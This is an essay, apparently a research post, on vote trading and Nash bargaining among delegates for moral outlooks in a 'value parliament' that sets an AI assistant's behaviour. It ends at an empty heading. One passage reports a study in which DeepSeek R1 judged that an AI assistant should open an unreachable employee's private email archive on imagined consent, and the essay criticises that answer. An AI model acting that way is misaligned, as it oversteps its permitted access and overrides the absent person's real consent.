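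The proof starts with a voter who doesn't trade. If every voter is equally likely to be on either side, other people's trades are as likely to move the shares in her favour as against her. These effects cancel on average, so she expects to do as well as if trading were illegal. Anyone who chooses to trade must therefore expect to do at least that well.

In Jones's uniform case, an average trade under majority rule changes the sum by −0.082, because a trade matters only when one more bystander loses than wins. With vote shares, a trade shifts the result slightly however the bystanders are split, and their gains and losses cancel. Only the traders' net gain remains, which is about +0.06 by the same calculation.

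The cancellation fails if people know who is on which side. Xefteris and Ziros studied that case in *Strategic vote trading under complete information* (2018). Under majority rule, no one trades. With vote shares, there is always an equilibrium in which the two parties' strongest supporters buy everyone else's votes. In large elections, each party's final share is roughly proportional to how much its strongest supporter values winning. If 80 per cent of voters favour one party and its strongest supporter values winning at 10, while the other party's strongest supporter values it at 30, the smaller party ends up with about three-quarters of the votes. Total welfare can easily be lower than without trade.

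A value parliament probably falls between the two models, since delegates know which settings the others favour but perhaps not how strongly. A and B can therefore predict that their trade on P and Q will hurt C. The guarantee that nobody expects to lose doesn't hold when delegates' positions are publicly known.

### Gains that some people missed

*Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems* (Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros, 2021) compared vote shares with majority rule in a laboratory experiment where subjects traded votes for money. The theory predicts that trading improves welfare with vote shares but may reduce it under majority rule, especially when people have similarly strong preferences. In a majority-rule market, one person ends up deciding, and when preferences are similarly strong, that person's gain cannot make up for ignoring everyone else. The results supported both predictions.

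But the gains were less widespread than the theory suggests. Although total payoffs rose under the vote-share rule, a substantial share of subjects consistently lost from trading. One plausible reason is that the theorem assumes voters trade at sensible prices, while real people can sell too cheaply or overpay, as the Caltech students did. In a value parliament, a delegate who bargained badly would hurt the people whose values it represents. Two value systems with equal numbers of adherents could fare differently because one had a more skilful delegate.

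### Shares as degrees

A vote-share rule can also work without randomness, if a proposal's share of the votes determines how fully it is carried out. If P won two-thirds of the votes, for example, the assistant would follow it in two-thirds of its conversations. Jones mentions a model of this kind by Samsonov, Solé-Ollé and Xefteris, in which people trade votes for votes and the number of votes sets the strength of a reform. No single vote causes a jump in the outcome, so vote trading becomes an ordinary market again. Because this model needs no money, it is closer to a value parliament than models in which people sell votes.

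Suppose 100 delegates vote on two issues, and each cares about only one. Fifty care about the first, with 35 in favour and 15 against. The other 50 care only about the second, and 40 of them happen to vote against the proposal on the first. Majority rule rejects that proposal by 55 votes to 45. No two delegates can change the result by swapping votes, so no pair has a reason to start. If the proposal instead takes effect in proportion to its share of the vote, every useful swap brings a small gain. If each of the 50 who care about the first issue obtains one extra vote on it from someone who doesn't, support rises from 45 to 70 per cent. If each of those 50 would gain or lose 1 from the proposal taking full effect, the sum of their gains and losses rises from 9 to 14.

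The vote-share rule always gives some weight to the side that cares less in total, which protects that side but lowers the total. If 60 delegates favour a proposal, 40 oppose it and all care equally, adopting it outright under majority rule yields a total of 20 (60 minus 40), while giving it a 60 per cent share yields 12. A parliament might reasonably accept that loss to prevent a bare majority from taking everything, but it should not expect vote shares to raise the total on issues where the majority cares as much as the minority.

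The arithmetic also assumes that two-thirds of a policy, or a two-thirds chance of it, is worth two-thirds as much as the whole. This is often close to true for budgets but may be badly wrong for moral outlooks. In Newberry and Ord's dinner example, one view forbids pork absolutely, so eating it on only a third of evenings would still break the rule. The civil libertarians might likewise be little reassured by an assistant that keeps no records for a third of its users if nobody can tell which third they belong to.

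## One bargain for the whole parliament compared with trades between pairs

A vote-share rule helps the civil libertarians (C) by leaving them something to trade after the traditionalists (A) and the animal-welfare advocates (B) have made a deal. A parliament could go further and forbid any deal that leaves a delegation out. In the shared assistant example, the trade between A and B gives them 4 each and gives C −4. Passing P, Q and R together gives A and B 3 each and C 1, which all three prefer to the 0 they each get without trading. This package is a trade among all three delegations, in which each accepts two settings it dislikes in return for the one it wants.

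The same change removes the Riker–Brams paradox. Suppose all three voters must consent to any departure from the result without trading, which gives each of them 2. No combination of the six proposals gives the voters more than 6 in total, so one voter can gain only if another falls below 2. That voter refuses, and everyone keeps the 2 they would have lost by trading in pairs. In both examples, the harm comes from leaving people out of deals, not from trading itself.

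### Multiplying the gains

Requiring everyone's consent rules out bad deals but doesn't determine which good deal to adopt. If the parliament can adopt settings with some probability, countless deals would benefit all three delegations. For example, adopting R for certain and P and Q with an 80 per cent chance each gives them 2.2, 2.2 and 1.8.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. For every possible deal, take each party's gain over that point and multiply the gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product. When parties have unequal weights, such as different shares of the seats, the formula raises each gain to the power of that party's weight:

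**(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ**

Here u is what a party gets from the deal, d is what it gets at the disagreement point, and w is its weight. Deals that give any party less than its d are excluded.

The three delegations have equal weights, so the exponents don't affect the choice. With the untraded result as the disagreement point, the full package has a product of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. If R stays certain and the chance of both P and Q is lowered to x, A and B each gain 4x − 1 and C gains 5 − 4x. The product (4x − 1)² × (5 − 4x) is largest when x is 11/12.

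| Outcome | A | B | C | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraded result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B trade | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | not allowed |
| P, Q and R all pass | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| R passes, P and Q with probability 11/12 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 20/3 | about 9.48 |

The lottery takes a third of a point from each of A and B and gives a third of a point to C. This lowers the sum slightly but raises the product, because C starts with much less. If the parliament rules out lotteries, the full package wins, since it is the only definite outcome that all three prefer to the untraded result.

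Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's solution satisfies:

- Stretching or shrinking one party's scale changes nothing.
- No other available deal is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing a deal that would have lost anyway doesn't affect the choice.

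The first condition makes the solution attractive to a parliament that has no common scale. If C multiplied all its numbers by ten, the same deal would win, because every product would be ten times as large. But C can still gain by exaggerating only some of its numbers. If it claims to lose 3 instead of 2 on each of P and Q, the formula cuts the chance of P and Q to 23/36, or about 64 per cent. Measured by its true numbers, C then gets about 2.4 instead of 1.3, while A and B fall to about 1.6 each.

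Weights have a limited effect. If A and B each had two-fifths of the seats and C had one-fifth, the formula would adopt all three settings for certain, and C would still get 1. A small delegation gets a smaller share of the gains but never falls below the disagreement point.

### What each delegation gets if talks fail

In a negotiation between companies or countries, the disagreement point is a fact about what would happen without a deal. Imaginary delegates have no such fact to appeal to. The philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ran into this problem when they turned Bostrom's idea into a formal model, in which the parties are moral theories and the weights are a person's credences. They propose three reasonably natural candidates and see none as uniquely right:

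- **The worst case:** each party gets the lowest value that any available option would give it.
- **The random dictator:** each party's favourite option has a chance equal to that party's weight.
- **A fixed fallback:** something that doesn't depend on the list of options, such as doing nothing.

The shared assistant example shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the Nash solution for each candidate and for one more, in which A and B make their own trade if talks fail. Doing nothing here means adopting no settings, which is also the result without trading.

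| If talks fail | Disagreement point (A, B, C) | Nash solution | What A, B and C get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes | 0, 0, 0 | R certain, P and Q at 11/12 | 2.67, 2.67, 1.33 |
| Worst case | −2, −2, −4 | all three certain | 3, 3, 1 |
| Random dictator | 1, 1, 1/3 | R certain, P and Q at 17/18 | 2.78, 2.78, 1.22 |
| A and B trade | 4, 4, −4 | P and Q certain, no R | 4, 4, −4 |

The three candidates from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give nearly the same result. The last row is very different because bargaining changes nothing there. A and B already have 8 between them, the most any combination of settings can give them, so C has nothing to offer them.

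A bargain for the whole parliament therefore protects C only if A and B can't fall back on a separate deal. A and B would also want to abandon the joint bargain afterwards, so the parliament would have to make it binding and ban trades between pairs. It would also have to stop delegates from threatening to make the fallback worse for one another.

The worst-case candidate has a flaw that matters to anyone who controls the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has four applications and divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

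| Proposal | All-species view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, because each of the other proposals is at least as good on both views and better on one. With equal credences and only the first three proposals, the worst case is 10 for the all-species view and 0 for the humans-only view. Eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains over the worst case, 5 × 9 = 45, against 0 for either of the others. Adding the migraine research lowers the all-species view's worst case to −50. The cash now scores 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease programme 65 × 9 = 585, so the cash wins. A developer could steer a value parliament the same way, by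 adding options that nobody would choose and that would be a disaster for one delegation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point to the remedy of taking the worst case only from Pareto optimal options.

Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a disagreement point modelled on a market, an approach Plant (2022) explored earlier in *Wheeling and dealing*. Each theory's representative gets a share of the person's money in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it alone or make contracts with the others. Their example is Jane, who is torn between a view that wants more happy people and a view that it is wrong to create anyone. If each representative spends its half alone, one pays for a fertility programme and the other for contraception. The two cancel out, so the result is worth 0 on both views. Giving everything to malaria nets would be worth 3 on both, so the representatives sign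 a contract to do that.

For the assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to let each delegation choose the settings for a third of all conversations. Without contracts, the delegations would get 1, 1 and 1/3, the same as under the random dictator.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also leave the weights out of the product. They call this unimportant for their purposes, but it could matter in a parliament. Without weights, a value system could increase its influence by registering as two delegations, because the formula would multiply by its gain twice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that splitting a party in two makes no difference when the product is weighted.

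### One decision or many

When there are only two options and the parties disagree about them, there is no compromise option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution is then a lottery in which each option's chance equals the credence in the view that favours it, provided the disagreement point is the worst case. Greaves gets the same lottery in her lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, with the random dictator as the disagreement point. Her example is a person who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Under the model, this person should eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however serious the wrong is on the minority view.

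A third option can change this. Suppose each of two theories values its own favourite at 1, its rival's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. The Nash solution picks the compromise whenever neither theory has more than 70 per cent of the credence. In the earlier example of 60 delegates for option X and 40 for option Y, both sides valued the compromise at 8 out of 10, so the Nash solution would choose it too.

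Making several decisions together also creates room for compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Each cell gives the value according to utilitarianism first and common sense second.

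| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions separately, under the model she flips a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she decides both questions at once, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which has a value of 9 under both theories. Under utilitarianism the money matters 19 times as much as the killing, and under common sense the reverse is true. As in a vote trade, each theory loses on the question that matters less to it and wins on the other.

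Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this sensitivity a serious fault and call it the problem of small worlds. Nobody can plan a whole life at once, so a usable theory should give roughly the same advice however a person divides up her decisions, and their bargaining theory doesn't. They argue that maximising expected value avoids this particular problem if the moral theories agree that the issues are separable.

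Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary. In their view, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily choose among four combinations, so she should, but no human can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what being able to decide on a plan means.

Applied to a value parliament, this principle would favour very large bargains, since software can handle many issues at once. If preferences are separable and lotteries are allowed, the calculation is fairly easy even for a thousand issues, because a computer only has to adjust one probability per issue until the product stops rising. Finding out what each issue is worth to every delegation would be much harder, and the bargain couldn't include questions that hadn't come up yet.

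The grouping also determines whether the shared assistant gets any settings. If all three delegations must agree and they bargain over P, Q and R one at a time, each setting has two opponents and fails. If the list has only two settings, the delegation whose favourite is missing loses from both and refuses. All three delegations gain only from a bargain that covers all three settings, so whoever draws up the list still has a great deal of power.

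### Why the model's inventors doubted it

The main alternative to the bargaining model is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is the average moral value of an action across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. Applied to a parliament, this rule resembles the utilitarian sum, and it needs a common scale for the theories. One version rescales the theories so that their values have the same spread, measured for instance by the variance across the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt chose this version as their main standard of comparison.

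They found that both approaches let a theory prevail on the issues it considers unusually important. Both can also ignore hopeless options if the designer calculates the worst case, or the spread, from Pareto optimal options alone.

The approaches differ on risk. Maximising the Nash product gives the same answer as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, and a logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows. The Nash solution therefore favours a moderate gain for every theory over a large gain for one and a small gain for another. This can look like an advantage, because many people who can't decide between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals want to split their money, and the Nash solution splits it in proportion to their credences.

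However, the formula counts only how good an option is on average by each theory's standards. It therefore scores giving 60 per cent of the money to the poor and 40 per cent to animals the same as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to the poor and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, and conclude that the model gives the popular answer for the wrong reason. The same objection applies to the assistant. The formula scores a one-off lottery with an 11/12 chance of adopting P the same as a rule that applies P in 11 conversations out of 12, but religious traditionalists might well see them very differently.

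The bargaining model is less prone to fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory determines a person's decisions because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Multiplying all the values a theory assigns by the same factor doesn't change which deal has the largest Nash product, so large stakes alone can't cause fanaticism in this model.

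A small theory can still get its way outright if the other side badly needs an agreement. Suppose a theory with 1 per cent of the credence wants one option, a theory with 99 per cent wants another, and the small theory would be no worse off without a deal than if it lost. Under the bargaining formula, the small theory wins outright only if the large theory would lose at least 99 times as much from a breakdown as from giving in. That is an extreme case, though a parliament might come closer to it if failure to agree shut the AI down than if it left the existing settings in place.

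Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining model inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of small worlds and the treatment of risk. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree. A working-paper version, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023), repeated this verdict. The article published under the same title in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) left open which of the two is better.

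Their doubts concern one person who is unsure what is right, and some of them seem weaker when the delegates represent different people. For a single person, it may be reasonable to accept a loss according to one theory for a larger gain according to another, since the same person makes the decision either way. But C's supporters get nothing from a gain to A and B, so there is a stronger case for a procedure that tends to avoid sacrificing them. The problem of small worlds, however, is just as serious for a parliament.

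### What unanimity costs

Suppose R is not on the list. C would lose 2 points from each of P and Q and has nothing to gain. Any deal between A and B, including a lottery, hurts C, so C blocks it, and A and B each give up 4 points to spare C a total loss of 4. C could still block the deal if it stood to lose only a hundredth of a point. In Ali's bargaining games with GPT-4.1, a unanimity rule similarly blocked most offers.

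Greaves's slides describe a case where one party is completely indifferent between all the options. Its gain is always 0, so the product of the parties' gains is 0 for every deal and the model gives almost no guidance. Kaczmarek and colleagues face a milder version in the case of George, who is deciding whether to buy his dream car or save a child's life. His common-sense view permits either, so its representative has no reason to sign or refuse a contract with the utilitarian representative. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both outcomes are acceptable.

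A parliament could leave indifferent delegations out of the product, but not a delegation that cares very slightly. Suppose a fourth delegation loses 0.01 from every setting because it would rather the assistant had no settings at all. Every possible change hurts it, so all three settings fail. The formula ignores differences in scale, which prevents exaggeration but also gives a mild objection the same force as a grave one.

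Requiring compensation is a less drastic protection than a veto. A and B could then trade over C's objection as long as they made up C's loss. With R on the list, they could do this by supporting it. If R passes with a probability of 80 per cent, C gets −4 + 0.8 × 5 = 0, and A and B get 3.2 each. C is no worse off than without a trade, but it doesn't share in the gains as it does under the Nash solution.

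This compensation rule blocks the trades it should in the assistant example. If C lost 5 on each of P and Q instead of 2, A and B would have to make up a loss of 10, and R would give C only 5 even if R were certain. But C has a reason to overstate its loss, and a parliament without money can compensate C only if the agenda includes something C wants, such as R. If it doesn't, the rule lets C veto the trade.

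Requiring only a large majority would keep the fourth delegation's tiny objection from blocking a package. If a package needed three-quarters of four equal delegations, A, B and C could adopt all three settings without the fourth. But they could also do so if the fourth delegation stood to lose 10 instead of 0.01, because the result depends on how many delegations object, not how much they lose. With three equal delegations, a two-thirds threshold lets A and B proceed without C, and any higher threshold gives each delegation a veto.

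Large majorities would work better in a parliament of many small delegations where different people lost each time. But a value system that held 5 per cent of the seats and always lost would have no protection.

A parliament could also ration vetoes. A delegation with one veto for every twenty packages would have a reason to save it for something serious, much as people save storable votes. C would probably use its veto on the trade between A and B, and the fourth delegation might let the three settings pass if it expected something worse later. These choices would reveal something about how strongly delegations object, without requiring a common scale. But delegations could still bluff, and one with two serious objections could block only one of the packages.

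### Having an AI imagine the bargain

The people affected by a decision can rarely negotiate with one another, so an AI might work out what they would have agreed to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* for AI systems that must deal with people whose values conflict. Contractualism is the family of moral views that base right action on what people would agree to under fair conditions. "Resource-rational" means that the AI should spend effort on imagining the agreement only when the result justifies it. In an ordinary case, it follows an accepted rule, which Levine and colleagues regard as a low-effort substitute for a bargain. In an unusual, high-stakes case, it simulates the negotiation.

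One way to formalise the ideal is as a Nash product of everyone's gains over a baseline without cooperation. The AI picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. This subtraction reintroduces the problem of scale. Multiplying one person's numbers by ten doesn't change which deal has the largest product, but it makes every product ten times as large relative to the penalty. The AI might then choose a method that uses more computation only because somebody had used bigger numbers.

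Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The main test had 240 short stories about an AI agent that could break a rule. In the 120 easy cases, breaking it would bring a small benefit to one person and serious harm to another. In the 120 hard cases, it would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. They gave the models one of four prompts:

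1. Answer yes or no without further guidance.
2. Find the relevant rule and apply it.
3. Simulate a negotiation between everyone involved and follow its result.
4. Decide first whether the case calls for a rule or a simulated negotiation.

All four prompts produced nearly perfect answers on the easy cases. On the hard ones, the models that followed rules did badly, and those that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect but produced the most text. The prompt that let the model choose a method kept most of that accuracy and produced less text than simulating a negotiation, but more than following rules. It helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

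These scores measure agreement with answers written by Levine and colleagues, who labelled an answer correct if it produced mutual benefit. The negotiation prompt also told the models to maximise mutual benefit and treat the result as the moral answer. High accuracy therefore shows that the models can follow this method when the story states the benefits, but not that the method gives morally better answers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and more realistic cases.

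The stories are also much simpler than a value parliament's decisions. Each has a single yes-or-no question, so nobody can give way on one issue to gain on another. In the hard cases everyone benefits, so the simulated parties have little to bargain about. A test closer to the shared assistant would give a model several issues on which the parties' interests conflict and compare its proposed package with the Nash solution.

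One of the hard cases shows a more basic danger. An AI project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, an employee who can't be reached. Without it, the team may lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 reasoned that Chloe would probably consent because she would benefit too, and it answered that the assistant should open the archive. Levine and colleagues count this answer as correct.

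But Chloe hasn't consented, and the AI that imagined her agreement is also the one seeking the email. A veto protects C because its delegates can refuse. If the same system proposes a package and simulates C's reply, it can misjudge what C cares about and wrongly conclude that C approves, and no vote will reveal the mistake. Levine and colleagues suggest that actual negotiation is especially important in new situations with many parties. They also suggest that AI debaters could each represent a stakeholder while a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain they reach.

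## Prohibitions, comparisons between outlooks, and threats

Buchanan and Tullock's farmers could all put a price on a repaired road, and they paid in the same dollars. Delegates for moral outlooks may be unable to trade this way, because some outlooks forbid certain acts whatever anyone offers in return, and there is no agreed unit for comparing a loss to the civil libertarians (C) with a gain to the traditionalists (A). Threats are another problem. Legislators make them too, but they have to face their colleagues and voters afterwards. Delegates in an imagined parliament have no such restraint unless its designer adds one.

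### Trades that survive a prohibition

A delegate has a lexical preference for one good over another if no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name comes from dictionary order, in which a word's second letter matters only among words with the same first letter. Suppose the animal-welfare advocates (B) have a lexical preference for Q, the meat-recipe setting. They will never give up a pivotal vote on Q, but they will give up votes on P, the setting about mocking religion, or R, the one about records, to get Q. A and B therefore trade as before.

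B's original numbers already work this way, since every combination with Q gives B at least 3 and every combination without Q gives B at most 0. The same goes for A with P and for C with R. A lexical preference leads to different choices only when the parliament uses lotteries or vote shares. A delegation that values Q at 5 would accept a 10 per cent cut in Q's chance of passing, a loss of 0.5, to be rid of R, a loss of 1. A delegation with a lexical preference for Q would refuse a cut of any size.

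Other prohibitions concern what a person does, regardless of the results. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines a constraint as a ban on a type of act that holds even if one such act would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. Someone under a constraint against lying may not lie even to stop two other people from lying.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, argues that constraints leave many trades open, because they rule out only trades that require a person to do something she herself thinks is forbidden. In the assistant example, suppose C believes that voting for any restriction on speech, including P, is always wrong. C can no longer trade with A, who wants a vote for P, but C can still trade with B, and A and B can still trade with each other.

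But if each possible trade is equally likely to come first, C's principle lowers its own average payoff from 2/3 to −1/2 and A's from 2 to 1. B has nothing to do with the prohibition, but its average payoff rises from 2 to 4 because it is now a party to every deal.

The form of a deal also matters more than it would to the farmers. C gains 1 if P, Q and R all pass, but it can't vote for a package that contains P. If C abstains, the package still passes under majority rule, but under a unanimity rule it passes only if an abstention counts as consent. It is harder to say whether C may give A its ballot on P, knowing how A will cast it. Ord notes that someone might think it wrong to lie to prevent suffering, but not wrong to persuade another person to tell the lie. C could hand over its ballot on that view, but not on one that also forbids helping.

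*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discusses ways to express prohibitions in numbers. One participant suggested voting on complete courses of action, with a value of 1 for every acceptable course and 0 for every unacceptable one. A delegation with these values would trade away anything it considered merely desirable. But once a single violation was unavoidable, every remaining course would score 0, and the delegation would have no reason to resist further violations. Another participant suggested a bloc that never bargains and always votes for the one option it considers right. If such a bloc had more than half the seats, it would decide every vote.

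### For and against trading principles

Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Both think this makes the world better. People with opposite views can trade too. A supporter and an opponent of gun control who each planned to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign could send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead, if both think Oxfam is a good charity.

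Ord's best-known practical cases are vote trades. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites paired Ralph Nader supporters in swing states with supporters of the Democratic candidate in safe states. Each voted for the other's favourite, so the Democratic votes were cast where they could affect the result. A federal appeals court later held that the constitution protects such efforts "when conducted honestly and without money changing hands".

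Ord argues that moral trade can fit even virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do and may seem the outlook least suited to such trade. He cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, at first for the wrong reasons. Paul may likewise grow more compassionate by eating as a compassionate person would. This defence doesn't carry over well to a parliament, because a software delegate acquires no habits by voting for Q, and neither do the traditionalists it represents.

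Bernard Williams gave the classic argument on the other side in 1973. He imagined Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious because they ignore each person's special responsibility for what he does. He argued that someone who treats his deepest commitments as one more item to exchange loses his integrity. Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), defended compromise in general but ruled out agreements that establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, even for the sake of peace.

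Margalit's position is easier to build into a parliament than Williams's. A designer can take a few kinds of outcome off the agenda, so that no delegate can obtain them by trading votes. Williams's concern is integrity, which depends on who does what and why. A software delegate has no integrity to lose, but the people it represents do, and they may be appalled to learn that it voted for something they abhor.

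Pelc (2025) studied people's attitudes to moral trade over ethically fraught issues and concluded that such trade could improve welfare in polarised societies. Attitudes varied with people's type of moral reasoning, how religious they were, and the design of the exchange. A religious delegation and a secular one might therefore need different permissions to trade.

### Who gives a delegate permission

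Political theorists distinguish representatives who repeat their constituents' views from trustees, who use their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Delegates who trade votes need to act as trustees, because they have to estimate how much of one thing their constituents would accept in return for another. A survey can establish that traditionalists oppose Q, but it rarely asks how many meat-recipe warnings they would put up with in return for less mockery of religion.

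In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle the two roles. They invented biographies for 100 Americans and had four models vote on policies on each person's behalf. In one condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the other, it estimated what a "yes" and a "no" would be worth to the person in the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

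On policies that divide experts, the trustee votes moved towards the model's default when the formula favoured the long term. Agreement with that default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was especially large for Republican and lower-income profiles. On questions where experts largely agree, such as the need to cut carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the expert view. But the models' defaults already matched that view, so drift towards the defaults could explain both results.

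The people were imaginary and the models are now several generations old, so the size of the drift may not carry over. The mechanism still matters for trading. A model asked what is really best for religious traditionalists might conclude that they would get over losing a principle, because the model itself doesn't hold it.

One answer is to let each value system's adherents list the principles that their delegate may not trade. Delegations would have some reason to list them honestly, since A would lose its trade with B, worth 4, if it falsely listed its opposition to Q as untradeable.

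### Issues that hang together

Lexical preferences can still be separable, since a delegate can put Q above everything else and judge each setting without regard to the others. Separability fails instead because one principle often governs several issues. A participant in the LessWrong thread gave the example of two bills, one declaring that cows are people and the other that nobody should eat people. A delegate who opposes eating humans but not cows will support the second bill if the first fails and oppose it if the first passes.

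Delegates could instead value whole combinations of decisions, but the number of combinations doubles with every issue, reaching 1,024 for ten bills. Several earlier proofs also fail, including the proof that two pivotal votes are needed, the argument that only the untraded result can be the Condorcet winner, and the use of scores to show why trades between pairs run out. A parliament could restore separability by grouping linked settings into one issue, but this would give more power to whoever does the grouping.

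### What needs a common scale

Trades and Pareto comparisons don't need a common scale for all delegates, as the Riker–Brams example showed. Ord plots the options open to two people with different moral views and notes that finding the Pareto optimal ones requires only a ranking of the options under each view.

Many findings about vote trading need more than this.

| What must be known | Findings that depend on it |
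|---|---|
| Each delegate's own ranking | The Riker–Brams paradox; majority cycles; the fact that A and B's trade hurts C; Pareto optimality when any group may trade |
| Each delegate's own scale, to weigh chances or fractions | Vote shares; the Nash solution; the half-and-half packages that leave every voter worse off |
| One scale for all delegates | Whether A and B's trade is good on balance; Jones's estimates of the harm from trading; comparisons of vote markets with majority rule; the welfare gains from storable votes and quadratic voting |

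The laboratory experiments paid everyone in money, which gave them a common scale for gains and losses. A value parliament has to choose such a scale before it can judge whether a trade that helps two delegations and hurts a third does more good than harm. Without one, it can still rely on the finding that trades may hurt outsiders or even everybody.

Ord sees the same obstacle to measuring the gains from moral trade. The size of the gains would be clear if trading made the world 10 per cent better according to every moral theory. But the percentage would differ between theories, so someone would have to decide how much each theory counts and what its percentage is a percentage of. Many theories would also be incompatible with putting a number on the difference.

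### Four scales and two verdicts

Newberry and Ord describe the main attempt at a solution, which is to normalise the outlooks by rescaling their values so that each has an equal say. The simplest version sets each outlook's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. Another gives every outlook's values the same variance, as the main rival to the bargaining model does. They report that Cotton-Barratt, Ord and a third colleague found in 2020 that equalising variance was the most promising of these methods. A participant in the LessWrong thread instead proposed using a 1 per cent chance of getting one's way on everything as a currency.

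We can apply all of these to the version of A and B's trade where C loses 5 on each of P and Q. The normalised figures use all eight combinations of the three settings and are rounded.

| Scale | A and B's joint gain | C's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as given | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 1.14 | 0.67 | +0.48 |
| Equal variance | 3.08 | 2.31 | +0.77 |
| Getting one's way on everything is worth 1 more than the untraded result | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |

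The trade is harmful on two scales and beneficial on the other two. C cares strongly about all three settings, so the range and variance methods shrink each of its losses to keep its total influence in line with the others'. This stops a delegation from gaining power by calling everything vital, but it also penalises a delegation that really does consider everything vital.

Normalising also makes an outlook's weight depend on what is on the agenda. With the original numbers, C's best and worst outcomes are 9 apart, so its loss of 4 from P and Q counts as 0.44. Adding a setting that would mean a loss of 6 for C widens the range to 15, and the same loss from P and Q then counts as 0.27. Proposing something that a delegation hates would therefore reduce that delegation's weight on everything else. Newberry and Ord point out that normalisation can conflict with the principle that a choice between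 two options shouldn't depend on which others are available. A long fixed list of decisions would reduce the problem but make the method harder to apply.

Prohibitions fit none of these scales. If a forbidden act counts as infinitely bad, a delegation with one seat in a hundred determines the result of every calculation that includes the act. If the act counts as 0 and everything else as 1, the delegation's other concerns drop out of the calculation. Newberry and Ord add that, according to some outlooks, many options can't be compared, and on one understanding of this, even a tiny share of belief in such an outlook leaves the whole calculation without an answer.

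Some participants in the thread suspected that bargaining was only a disguised way of normalising. Another worked through an example that counts against bargaining being equivalent to any fixed normalising rule. Two theories, with two-thirds and one-third of the credence, disagree on two questions. The larger theory cares twice as much about the first question as the second, and the smaller theory cares twice as much about the second as the first. Any rule that treats the theories alike awards the first question to the larger theory and leaves the second exactly tied. The Nash solution, with the random dictator as the fallback, settles the second question in the smaller theory's favour with a probability of three-quarters. The scale that trading implies changes with the seats and the issues, so trading can't supply the missing scale.

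### A threat that costs nothing

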